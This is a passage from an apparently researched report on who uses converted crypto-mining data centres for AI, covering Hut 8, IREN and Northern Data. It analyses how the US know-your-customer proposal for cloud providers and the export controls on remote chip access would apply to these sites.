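The tenant's name may be material even if investors already know that the tenant can pay. According to The Energy Mag, Hut 8's shares rose almost 5% in overnight trading after the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, which suggests that some investors thought the new information mattered. But the news was mainly that Anthropic wanted the computing, because the *Financial Times* had identified Nvidia as the tenant a month earlier.

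The old 10% rule would have been of limited help to AI oversight. It depended on revenue, so it would not have applied to Beacon Point until the tenant began paying rent, in 2027 at the earliest. It would then have required Hut 8 to name Nvidia, but not Lambda or Anthropic, which are not Hut 8's customers.

Companies further along the chain may have to disclose more. Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. That total predates the news of the Lambda deal by two months, so it cannot be used to confirm the deal. Suppliers sometimes name Anthropic too.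 *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that SpaceX's prospectus describes a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's larger arrangements with Google and Amazon appear only within those companies' totals, since the rules do not always require a very large supplier to identify a very large customer.

### Reasons for secrecy, and who bears the cost

The Next Web suspects that Hut 8 stayed silent because its lease required it to. Hut 8 had good reason to publicize a tenant like Nvidia, and large technology companies routinely include confidentiality clauses in their leases. This doesn't explain why a tenant would want confidentiality.

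Bargaining is probably a large part of why tenants are not named. A company looking for hundreds of megawatts may be talking to several landlords at once, and each could ask for more if it knew how much the company needed and how soon. Rivals could also work out when an AI developer's next large block of computing would arrive. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid questions from other cloud customers about why it was finding a building for Lambda and not for them. These reasons weaken once the tenant has signed for everything it wants, so they justify withholding its name for some months better than for fifteen years.

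The security argument for withholding a tenant's name is that a finished model is worth stealing and AI chips are expensive and easy to damage. An intruder who knows which developer uses a building can better guess what is inside. Withholding the name at Beacon Point keeps that one useful fact private, but Hut 8 has published the site's county, size, design and opening date, and a gigawatt campus is impossible to hide. Withholding the name would do more good at a smaller site, like the one in the December lease, where Hut 8 has also withheld the location.

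Developers sometimes withhold a tenant's name to avoid local opposition. A famous technology company attracts more attention than an unknown developer, and residents may bargain harder over taxes or noise if they know how rich the eventual user is. The reporting on Beacon Point does not show that this was a motive there. It is the least appealing of the reasons for withholding a name, because it means keeping relevant information from the people who will live next to the site.

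Secrecy about tenants makes risk harder for investors to judge. The same few companies back many of these projects. The Next Web reports that Google, for example, now guarantees $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. An investor who holds bonds from four miners, each with an unnamed investment-grade tenant, can't tell whether those bonds depend on four companies or one.

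Researchers who track computing capacity have a similar problem. Using public reports, they could credit the same 350 megawatts to Hut 8, Nvidia, Lambda or Anthropic, and a careless count might include it more than once. A mistake would matter because, on the assumptions used for Saltbush's hall, 350 megawatts would power 250,000 H100s, which could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day training run.

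So far the delay has done little harm. The names came out at least four months before Beacon Point was due to have power, so nobody could have trained a model there in the meantime. But they came out because five sources broke confidences and because a newspaper found a $35 billion deal involving Nvidia and Anthropic worth investigating. CleanSpark's 175 megawatts may never get similar coverage.

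Government officials may know a tenant's name even when the public does not. The SEC can ask Hut 8 for the parts of a contract it has withheld, and county officials may learn a tenant's identity when they negotiate tax relief, often after promising to keep it confidential. Nvidia, Lambda or Anthropic could also give the information to a federal agency that asked. The public record does not show which agencies, if any, know who will use Beacon Point or the site in the December lease. An agency that started with only Hut 8's name would have to go through Nvidia and Lambda to reach Anthropic, but an agency using a customer-identification rule for cloud providers would probably start with Lambda.

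## IREN and smaller firms: miners that own the chips and rent them out

IREN, an Australian company that began as the bitcoin miner Iris Energy, combines the roles that Hut 8, Nvidia and Lambda reportedly divide at Beacon Point. An investigator would have to go through fewer companies at an IREN site, and IREN should know much more than a landlord does. But IREN's largest customer is Microsoft, which has cloud customers of its own.

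### The Microsoft contract

An IREN subsidiary signed the five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025. The chips go into four new buildings at Childress, Texas, called Horizon 1 to 4, each with about 50 megawatts of IT power, according to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025). BitcoinMiningStock's *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives the number of chips as 76,000. These figures imply that each chip, an Nvidia GB300, draws roughly 2.6 kilowatts, nearly twice as much as each H100 in Saltbush's hall.

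The same subsidiary agreed to buy the chips, servers and networking from Dell for about $5.8 billion. It has to pay Dell within 30 days of each shipment, but Microsoft's obligations begin only after it has tested and accepted the equipment. To help cover the gap, Microsoft pays 20% of the value of each batch before its delivery date, which comes to about $1.9 billion, or a third of the Dell bill. Microsoft gets this money back through lower fees after the second year, so the prepayment works like a loan. Early in 2026 IREN arranged a further $3.6 billion of debt for the Microsoft chips, leaving about $300 million to cover from other sources.

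IREN also has to pay for the buildings, which it estimated at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. That includes $2 million for finishing them quickly and $3 million for flexible racks and a design that can join 100 megawatts of chips into one cluster. With the chips, the total is $43 million to $45 million per megawatt, a little above J.P. Morgan's figure of $40 million for a business of this kind.

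IREN expects to keep 85% of the contract's revenue after running costs, or about $8.2 billion over the five years. That is well over the cost of the chips, but slightly less than the $8.6 billion to $9 billion that the chips and buildings cost together, before interest. So IREN is counting on the buildings, and perhaps the chips, to earn money after Microsoft leaves. Core Scientific doesn't run this risk with CoreWeave's chips, because CoreWeave owns them and can replace or resell them. Around 2031, IREN may also need a new user for 76,000 ageing but still powerful chips.

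Microsoft can claim credits if IREN delivers late, and can terminate the contract if IREN doesn't remedy the delay within a grace period.

### One building out of four

IREN (2026) announced that Microsoft had accepted Horizon 1, one of the four buildings, in August 2026. A GB300's peak 8-bit speed is about two and a half times an H100's, so if Horizon 1 holds a quarter of the 76,000 chips, it would have about 47,500 H100e. On the assumptions used for Saltbush's hall, a 90-day training run would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips, or about 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP using all four buildings.

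In August, The Energy Mag reported that IREN was commissioning Horizon 2 and still expected to deliver the last two buildings by the end of the year. On 5 November, IREN postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest. The chief executive blamed a network design change that Microsoft had requested to serve the newest frontier models, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). IREN said the change would cost it very little and carry no penalty.

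信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* relays a less flattering account from The Information, a technology news site. Microsoft had just spent about $5 billion less in a quarter than it expected because data centre capacity it planned to rent wasn't ready, and people familiar with the matter said IREN was one of the late suppliers. The two accounts could both be true, since IREN could have been late with the earlier work and then received a new request for the rest.

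IREN made $200 million from AI between July and September 2026, up from $71 million the quarter before, out of total revenue of $228 million, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026). That total was slightly below the $240 million of a year earlier, so up to then AI had replaced mining income without adding to it. EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) reports $20.3 billion of contracted work still to come, against AI services already bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, so most of IREN's cloud, like most of Riot's data centres, was not yet operating.

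IREN divided its AI revenue into $135 million from cloud services and $65 million from leasing. The leasing revenue very probably came from Microsoft. One-fourth of the Microsoft contract would bring in about $485 million a year, or $65 million over the 49 days from the announcement on 13 August to the end of September. Under American accounting rules, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls how a particular piece of equipment is used. If IREN has classified the Microsoft contract as a lease, its accountants have concluded that Microsoft controls how the chips at Horizon 1 are used, even though IREN owns them.

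### The other customers, named and unnamed

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared five of IREN's contract announcements and found that the later ones generally included less information that could be checked. The table is based on that comparison and gives every prepayment as a share of the cost of the chips.

| Announced | Customer | IT power | Value | Prepayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
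| November 2025 | Microsoft | 200 MW | $9.7 billion | 33% |
| May 2026 | Nvidia | Up to 60 MW | $3.4 billion | Not stated |
| July 2026 | Several AI developers, one unnamed | Not stated | $2.8 billion in total | About 45% |
| August 2026 | "A leading frontier AI lab" | Not stated | Not stated | 45–55% |
| November 2026 | Unnamed | Not stated | Not stated | 90% |

IREN estimates that the November customer will pay about $22 million a year for each megawatt of IT power, compared with Microsoft's $9.7 million. Newer, more expensive chips probably account for part of the difference. A shortage of computing power presumably accounts for the rest, and would also explain why customers agreed to pay so much in advance.

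IREN's finance chief said about two-thirds of the contracted work was with investment-grade customers. Microsoft and Nvidia make up about $13 billion of the $20.3 billion in contracts, so they probably account for nearly all of the investment-grade share. The remaining $7 billion or so would then come from AI companies with weaker credit. A large prepayment protects IREN if one of these companies fails, and it also reduces IREN's need to study the customer's finances. IREN still has to know who the customer is, because it receives hundreds of millions of dollars from the customer's bank before the service begins.

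Together AI and Fireworks AI, which have both renewed their contracts with IREN, run models for other companies and sell them access to computing. A start-up that adapts a model through Together AI could be using IREN's chips without knowing it, and IREN might never learn the start-up's name. Figure, another IREN customer, builds humanoid robots and is more likely to be the end user of the chips it rents.

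### Who might be using Microsoft's share

When the companies announced the Childress contract, a Microsoft executive described the chips as infrastructure "for our customers". Microsoft trains its own models and runs AI features in its office software, and its cloud customers include some of the largest AI developers. In late 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic committed to $30 billion. Some of their work could run at Childress without either developer having a contract with IREN.

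信報 reports that Microsoft also rents from CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale because it can't build data centres fast enough to meet demand. Microsoft adds the rented chips to a shared supply. It could give Horizon 1 to one developer for a year, move that developer to a building of its own when one is ready, and then fill the space with thousands of smaller customers. Microsoft wouldn't need a new contract with IREN for either change.

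The network request is the best public clue to Microsoft's plans for Childress. It suggests that Microsoft plans to run very large, recent models there, and "serve" usually means inference. It doesn't show whose models they are. A network good enough to spread one model's inference across many chips is also useful for training, so the buildings could switch to training later.

IREN installs the network and maintains the machines, so it could probably tell training from inference by the traffic between the chips. To find out whose work it is, IREN would have to ask Microsoft or look inside software that Microsoft controls.

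### HIVE and Hyperscale Data

Other miners have built much smaller clouds. HIVE Digital Technologies, a Canadian company, has a 32-megawatt site at Boden in northern Sweden, where hydroelectric power is cheap and the cold air helps cool the machines. Until September 2022, people could mine ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, with graphics processors, and HIVE owned tens of thousands of them. After the Ethereum network stopped using mining, HIVE began renting out some of its processors for AI and similar computing.

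Those older cards are too slow and too poorly connected to train a large model. HIVE has since bought better ones, including 504 Nvidia B200 chips in Manitoba, Canada, which it rented out early in 2026 on two-year contracts worth about $30 million. On the same assumptions as before, they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a fortieth of what Horizon 1 could do.

Hyperscale Data, an American company, runs bitcoin rigs and AI hardware on one campus in Dowagiac, Michigan. The site has about 30 megawatts of power, and the company has said it wants 340. When it announced the plan, it still needed agreements with energy suppliers and the money to build.

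Small companies' announcements should be read with particular care because many describe letters of intent. Such a letter can specify a customer, a price and a number of megawatts, but it usually leaves both sides free to walk away. The mandatory item for agreements on the SEC's Form 8-K covers only enforceable ones, so a company need not report a non-binding letter there, though it may still issue a press release about it. Counting the megawatts in these letters together with those in signed contracts would credit small miners with cloud capacity that may never be built. IREN's contract with Microsoft is much firmer. IREN committed to filing a copy with the SEC, and Microsoft has already accepted a quarter of the equipment.

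### Northern Data and the purpose of its chips

Northern Data, based in Frankfurt, mined cryptocurrency on a large scale before it built one of Europe's biggest AI clouds, with about 22,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. In 2021 it acquired more than 200,000 graphics cards, most of them at Boden, where HIVE also operates. Unlike bitcoin rigs, graphics cards could be used for either ether mining or AI work, which is how investigators came to ask what the company had been doing with its hardware.

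In September 2025 the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the European Union's finances, had Northern Data's premises in Germany and Sweden searched. It suspected value-added tax (VAT) fraud of more than €100 million. According to press reports, investigators were looking into whether the company had bought chips ostensibly for AI and cloud computing but used them to mine cryptocurrency.

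The distinction matters because a business that sells taxable services, such as renting out computing, can reclaim the VAT it pays on equipment. The Swedish tax authority considers mining for one's own account not to be a taxable service, since the miner has no identifiable customer, so the miner can't reclaim the VAT. At Sweden's standard rate of 25%, €100 million of VAT corresponds to €400 million of equipment.

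Northern Data said that it was cooperating and that the authorities seemed to have misunderstood the tax treatment of its cloud business and of the mining business it had closed in Sweden. The investigation was still open in November 2025, when the video platform Rumble agreed to take over the company in exchange for Rumble shares. A search shows only that prosecutors had grounds for suspicion. Northern Data's explanation is quite possible, because a company that moved from mining to cloud services over a few years, with some of the same cards, could honestly disagree with the tax authority about when the change took place.

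The plausibility of the allegation depends heavily on the type of chip. Mining with H100s after 2022 would have made little commercial sense, because the coins that graphics processors could still mine earned a small fraction of what AI customers would have paid for the same hours. The allegation is more plausible for older cards before September 2022, when mining ether was often their most profitable use and few AI developers wanted them.

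In 2024 Sweden's tax authority reported that 18 of the 21 mining companies it had examined had given misleading or incomplete information about their business. It demanded about 990 million kronor in tax, and some of the companies appealed. HIVE has its own dispute with the authority, over more than 300 million kronor of VAT on equipment and other costs at its Swedish subsidiaries. It argues that the authority has applied the law wrongly.

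An outsider would have struggled to settle any of these cases. Graphics cards draw steady power when they mine, but they can also do so during a long AI job. Chip suppliers' invoices show what somebody bought, and customs declarations may show the stated purpose, but neither shows how the chips were used afterwards. Internet traffic would be more useful evidence because a mine sends very little data, although a training run can also keep most of its traffic inside the building. The best evidence is in the company's own files: customer contracts, payments received, software logs, and any payouts from a mining pool, a group of miners that share their rewards. The prosecutors needed a search to get these records, and they only had to tell mining from cloud computing, which is much easier than working out which customer trained which model.

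### Better records and fewer people to read them

IREN, HIVE and Northern Data have to keep track of which account reserved which chips, for how long, and who paid. A landlord like Core Scientific doesn't have these records. An operator that also supplies the scheduling software could tell a regulator that one named customer had kept 10,000 chips working together for two months.

An operator sees less of what its biggest customers do, because they tend to bring their own software and may bar the operator from inspecting their work. It can therefore watch its small customers most closely, but they are the least able to train a very large model.

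The operator also needs staff to check what customers say about themselves. At HIVE's price, 504 chips bring in about $15 million a year, so a full-time compliance officer costing $150,000 would take 1% of revenue. The same salary is less than a hundredth of 1% of the revenue from the Microsoft contract, and Microsoft hardly needs its identity checked. A small cloud with hundreds of short-term customers has far more checking to do for each dollar it earns. If it was recently mining bitcoin, it may never have had to check customers before, because the bitcoin network doesn't check who its miners are.

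This weakness matters less if small clouds have too few chips for a large training run, but a customer can rent from several of them under different names. Training one model across distant sites is slow and awkward but possible. Northern Data's fleet was also large enough to matter by itself. If each chip is counted as an H100, 22,000 of them would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly half as much as Horizon 1.

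## The US proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

IREN, CoreWeave and Lambda know who pays for their chips, but no general US rule requires cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and tell the government when a foreigner used their machines to train a large AI model. Commerce never brought the rule into force. The department has since relied on export controls, which it extended to rented computing in November 2026, mainly for data centres outside the United States.

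### Two executive orders

The proposal began as a response to hackers abroad, who can rent an American server, attack someone from it and abandon it before investigators find out who was paying. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed executive order 13984, ordering the Commerce Department to write rules requiring providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of their foreign customers. IaaS customers rent computing power and run software of their own choice on it. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, after the checks that banks make on people who open accounts.

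President Biden's executive order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report when a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American computing services. Both orders draw on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. This helps explain why the proposal mostly concerns foreign customers.

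In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed a single rule to carry out both orders.

### Whether a landlord is a provider

The AGORA database of AI laws and policies reproduces the proposed rule's wording in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The rule defines an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) product as a service that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. The definition includes free trials and the rental of whole physical machines.

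A company that leases out a hall with power and cooling doesn't seem to fit this definition, because a colocation tenant like CoreWeave brings its own processors and decides how to run them. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the covered services as those where the customer pays for access to hardware it doesn't manage or control.

In one of the rule's worked examples, an American company agrees to train a large model for a foreign client on computers it keeps in another company's building. The company doing the training has to report it, but the example lists no duty for the building's owner.

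Someone could still argue that a landlord is a provider, because the definition includes "networks" and many data centre landlords sell network connections. The definition also says only that customers "typically" don't control the hardware, so a customer who does control it isn't automatically outside the rule. But a network connection can't run software without a processor, and processors are what matter in both the explanation and the example. Core Scientific, Riot, TeraWulf and Hut 8 would very probably have had no duties as landlords. If one of them also rented out its own servers, as IREN does, it would be a provider for that part of its business.

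The provider must also be a "US person". This includes companies organised under American law, their foreign branches and any person located in the United States. It excludes the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so an American cloud company could serve a customer through an Irish subsidiary without applying the rule. American resellers count as providers too, so if one company sells computing to another that resells it, each has to check its own foreign customers.

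### Which customers a provider would have to check

Under the rule, the customer is whoever signs a contract with the provider for an account, and a "beneficial owner" is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The provider first has to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners are all US persons, and can't simply accept a customer's word that it is American. If they are all US persons, the rest of the rule doesn't apply to the account.

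The proposed rule generally didn't cover domestic customers, but there were exceptions. For example, providers would have to check an American start-up whose founder lives in Toronto and owns 30% of it, unless the founder is a US citizen or permanent resident. If an American customer resold part of its account to a foreigner, providers would have to check that foreigner too.

The proposal's explanation and the text of its rule differ on what providers must ask Americans. According to the explanation, providers should collect a minimum set of details from every prospective customer, then verify only those of foreign customers. The rule's text requires those details only from foreign customers and owners, and lets providers decide what to ask everyone else. Either way, an American company's details would stay in the provider's files.

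The test could also miss some customers with close foreign ties. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Delaware is a US person because it is organised under American law. If no individual owns a quarter of it, the result depends on who has "substantial control", a term Commerce had not yet defined and asked for comments on. A provider that looked only for large individual shareholders might treat the subsidiary as an ordinary American customer.

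For each foreign customer, the provider would collect:

- its legal name, address and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, where it is registered and who its beneficial owners are;
- how it pays, including card, account or cryptocurrency wallet numbers;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which it logs in, with dates and times.

The provider could verify these details from documents or in some other way, as long as it formed a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

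Providers would have kept these records, including customers' names, until investigators asked for them. Each year, a provider would have sent Commerce a description of its checks, the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of any foreign accounts it had failed to verify. For most purposes, the rule would have created reliable records without giving the government a register of who was using American chips.

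### Resellers abroad and the training report

A foreign reseller opens an account with an American provider and sells some or all of the computing to others. Commerce has no direct authority over such a company, so the rule would have made the American provider responsible for it. The provider would have had to ensure that the reseller checked identities to the same standard, and give Commerce the reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

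The duty to report training was the part of the rule most relevant to AI oversight. Providers would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a sufficiently capable model. Foreign resellers would report to their American supplier, which would pass the information on. Commerce left the technical definition of such a model to later rules.

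The report would identify the foreign customer and its owners, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the run's start and end dates and the type of AI chip used. The provider would also have to describe any relevant security breaches in the past four years and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. Commerce would learn far more about a training run from this report than from a site's electricity meter.

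A provider would have to report only what it knew, but under the proposed rule that included what it was aware was highly probable, and it couldn't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. A cloud company that rented 20,000 chips to a foreign AI developer for three months would find it hard to claim ignorance, while one that rented 500 chips to an unfamiliar software company could do so more credibly. The rule didn't require providers to inspect their customers' work, although they would have to tell Commerce what tools they used to detect large training runs. When a customer divides a job among several providers, each sees only part of it and may not realise how large the whole job is.

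The wording also left a gap for training done on a foreigner's behalf. The reporting duty covered transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, but the rule exempted any account whose holder and owners were all American. If an American consultancy rented chips to train a model for a client in Dubai, the reporting duty would cover the work, but the account would seem to be exempt. Commerce would have had to resolve this in a final version.

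Under the proposal, the maximum civil fine was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Individuals who deliberately violated the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### What became of the proposal

President Trump revoked executive order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the specific instruction for the training report and the foreign resellers' identity checks. The revocation did not cover order 13984, so Commerce could still argue that it had authority to require basic checks on foreign customers. Reviving the training report would probably take a new order or an act of Congress.

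Commerce has done neither so far. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that Commerce has finalised any part of it since. As of December 2026, providers therefore have none of the duties in the 2024 text, though they may check their customers for other reasons, such as sanctions, fraud or export law.

### Renting chips that a company could not buy

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. While the proposal was unfinished, Chinese companies found that they could rent the restricted chips abroad. In June 2026 the government confirmed that a company needs a licence to export such chips to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*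 (2026).

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to export controls. A Malaysian data centre could legally buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese AI developer, as long as no other restriction applied. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and only instructions, data and results crossed the border.

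In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance were using this route to train their latest language models in data centres in South-East Asia. As of early 2026, such arrangements were generally understood to be legal. A developer can train a model as well on rented chips as on its own, so the export controls restricted where Chinese companies could train more than whether they could.

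Letting Chinese companies rent chips has some advantages over selling chips to them. An American supplier can cut off a customer's access at any time, which it can't do once it has shipped the chips. Rental also brings revenue to companies outside China that might otherwise go to Chinese chipmakers. But the supplier can use its power to cut off access only if it knows who the customer is, and the government can ask it to do so only if someone tells the government who the customer is.

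### Customer checks through export law

Commerce first responded with guidance in May 2025. It warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs that should prompt a chip seller to ask more questions. The guidance depended on knowing what a model was for, which is usually harder to establish than who is paying for it.

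Customer checks also became a condition of selling chips to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, which the bureau had previously refused by default. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that approval depends partly on KYC requirements, and that the government promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip licences in the Middle East. The government can set such conditions one licence at a time, without a general rule for cloud companies. But the conditions apply only when a licence is required, and a company installing chips in Texas doesn't need one.

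Members of Congress have tried to deal with rental more directly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give Commerce explicit power to control remote access to restricted chips. In June two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors still described renting as a way around the controls, so the earlier bill had evidently not solved the problem. Neither bill appears to have become law.

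Commerce acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre supplying a lot of computing to businesses based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers businesses whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Commerce exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks.

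The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Chip sellers and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. These would draw about one megawatt and, on the assumptions used for Saltbush's hall, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. The 504 newer chips that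 HIVE rents out in Canada would total about 18 million units, so renting them all to a Chinese company would exceed the limit.

The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several connected buildings. It would be much harder to add up the computing that a customer rents from several unrelated companies.

Morrison Foerster also calls some of Commerce's claims about whether earlier remote-access deals were legal "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice may therefore have to defend contracts they reasonably thought were lawful.

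The new rule probably does little about the converted mines in the United States. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a delivery from Dell to IREN in Texas is none of these, although the rule refers in one place to data centres "wherever located". The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the problem as remote access through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) A Chinese company that rented chips at Childress through an American cloud account would seem to be outside this rule, though other restrictions might apply. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered that case.

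### The 2024 rule at the five companies' sites

The table applies the 2024 text to one site for each company. For Corsicana and Beacon Point, it uses reported tenants and customers that the companies have not confirmed.

| Site | Provider | Provider's customer | Who escapes the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton (Core Scientific) | CoreWeave | Developers with CoreWeave accounts | Core Scientific; CoreWeave's American customers |
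| Corsicana (Riot) | None, if the tenant runs its own chips | None | Riot and Anthropic |
| Lake Mariner (TeraWulf) | Fluidstack, probably | Fluidstack's unnamed customers | TeraWulf; Google as guarantor; any American customers |
| Beacon Point (Hut 8) | Lambda | Anthropic, for about half the site | Hut 8; probably Nvidia; Anthropic |
| Childress (IREN) | IREN, then Microsoft | Microsoft, then its cloud customers | Microsoft as IREN's customer; Microsoft's American customers |

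Corsicana is the simplest case. If Anthropic installs and runs its own chips there, no one is renting out computing, so the rule wouldn't apply. People using Claude over the internet wouldn't change this, because they can't run their own software on the machines.

Fluidstack, the company at Lake Mariner, is British, so its status would depend on how it had organised its American business. A subsidiary registered in the United States would clearly be a provider. If the British company sold the computing directly, the machines would still be an American "product", but the company would be an American provider only if it counted as located in the United States. Commerce would presumably have argued that a business running a data centre in New York was located there. If that argument failed, Fluidstack would be neither an American provider nor a foreign reseller, because it doesn't buy its computing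 from an American provider.

Nvidia's position at Beacon Point depends on who owns the chips, which is still unclear. If Lambda owns them, Nvidia is another landlord. If Nvidia owns them and runs them for Lambda, Nvidia could be a provider and Lambda a reseller.

IREN would probably count as a provider at Childress under the proposed rule, even if its accountants treat the Microsoft contract as a lease. The rule covers whole machines reserved for one customer, and IREN still installs and maintains them. IREN would have to verify that Microsoft is American, and Microsoft would then have to check its own foreign customers. If a French developer trained a large model at Childress through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft would report the training, and IREN might never find out about it.

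The rule would therefore have been useful at Denton, Lake Mariner and Childress mainly if foreign customers were using them. The government would have learned almost nothing from it about training by Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or other large American developers. This isn't a flaw in a rule meant to catch hostile foreigners, but it seriously limits the rule's use for finding out who trains large models in general.

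### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Cloud companies objected to the cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, depending largely on how many companies it affected. The low estimate covers 25 providers, at about $11,000 each. The high estimate also includes all 1,812 American companies classified as telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell IaaS, and averages about $93,000 per company.

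An American cloud provider with the same revenue as HIVE's 504 chips, about $15 million a year, would spend around 0.6% of that revenue on compliance at the higher average, which is noticeable but probably not ruinous. The expense would be much harder to bear for a small web-hosting company with revenue of $1 million, which could not realistically host a large training run.

Commerce refused to exempt small companies as a group because hackers can use a small provider as easily as a large one. That makes sense for hacking, which needs only one server, but much less sense for AI. A rule aimed only at large models could exempt small providers and still cover most of the relevant training. Commerce did let resellers adopt their supplier's procedures, and it offered exemptions from the identity checks to providers with good programmes for preventing abuse, though they would still have had to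 report training.

i2Coalition (2024), a hosting industry trade group, also argued that the definition of IaaS had no coherent scope and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check would involve. The definition does go well beyond AI and ordinary cloud computing, to include services that speed up websites or translate web addresses into numerical ones. The looseness of the checks was partly deliberate, because companies had asked to match them to their own risks, but a provider facing heavy fines would reasonably want to know when it had done enough.

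Others raised privacy concerns, particularly under the European Union's data protection law. Commerce replied that the law either didn't protect the information or allowed its collection for this purpose. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and required providers to limit who could see the records. Still, a student in Berlin who signed up for a free trial would have had to hand over personal details under a rule partly meant for companies spending tens of millions of dollars on training. Setting a minimum size for the AI-related checks would have addressed the privacy concerns better.

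Foreign customers might leave for providers in other countries, and this objection is the hardest to assess. Some companies raised it about a separate power in the rule, which would have let Commerce ban or restrict accounts for particular countries or people. Commerce promised to consider the competitive harm before using that power. Customers cannot leave as easily when chips are scarce, and some of IREN's newer customers have agreed to pay about half or more of the chips' cost in advance. The November 2026 rule also requires overseas data centres to check for Chinese customers if they want American chips. A small business with modest needs could still move easily, but an AI regulator would have little interest in it.

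Some commenters thought that skilled hackers would lie about who they are. They probably would, and a shell company with a plausible director can get past many identity checks. The payment for a large training run is harder to hide. Even at Microsoft's relatively low price at Childress, 50 megawatts for 90 days would cost about $120 million, and a provider has commercial reasons to find out where that much money is coming from.

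### Proposals that cover more customers

Some earlier proposals focused more on how much computing a customer used than on nationality. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed to avoid affecting ordinary customers, and would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

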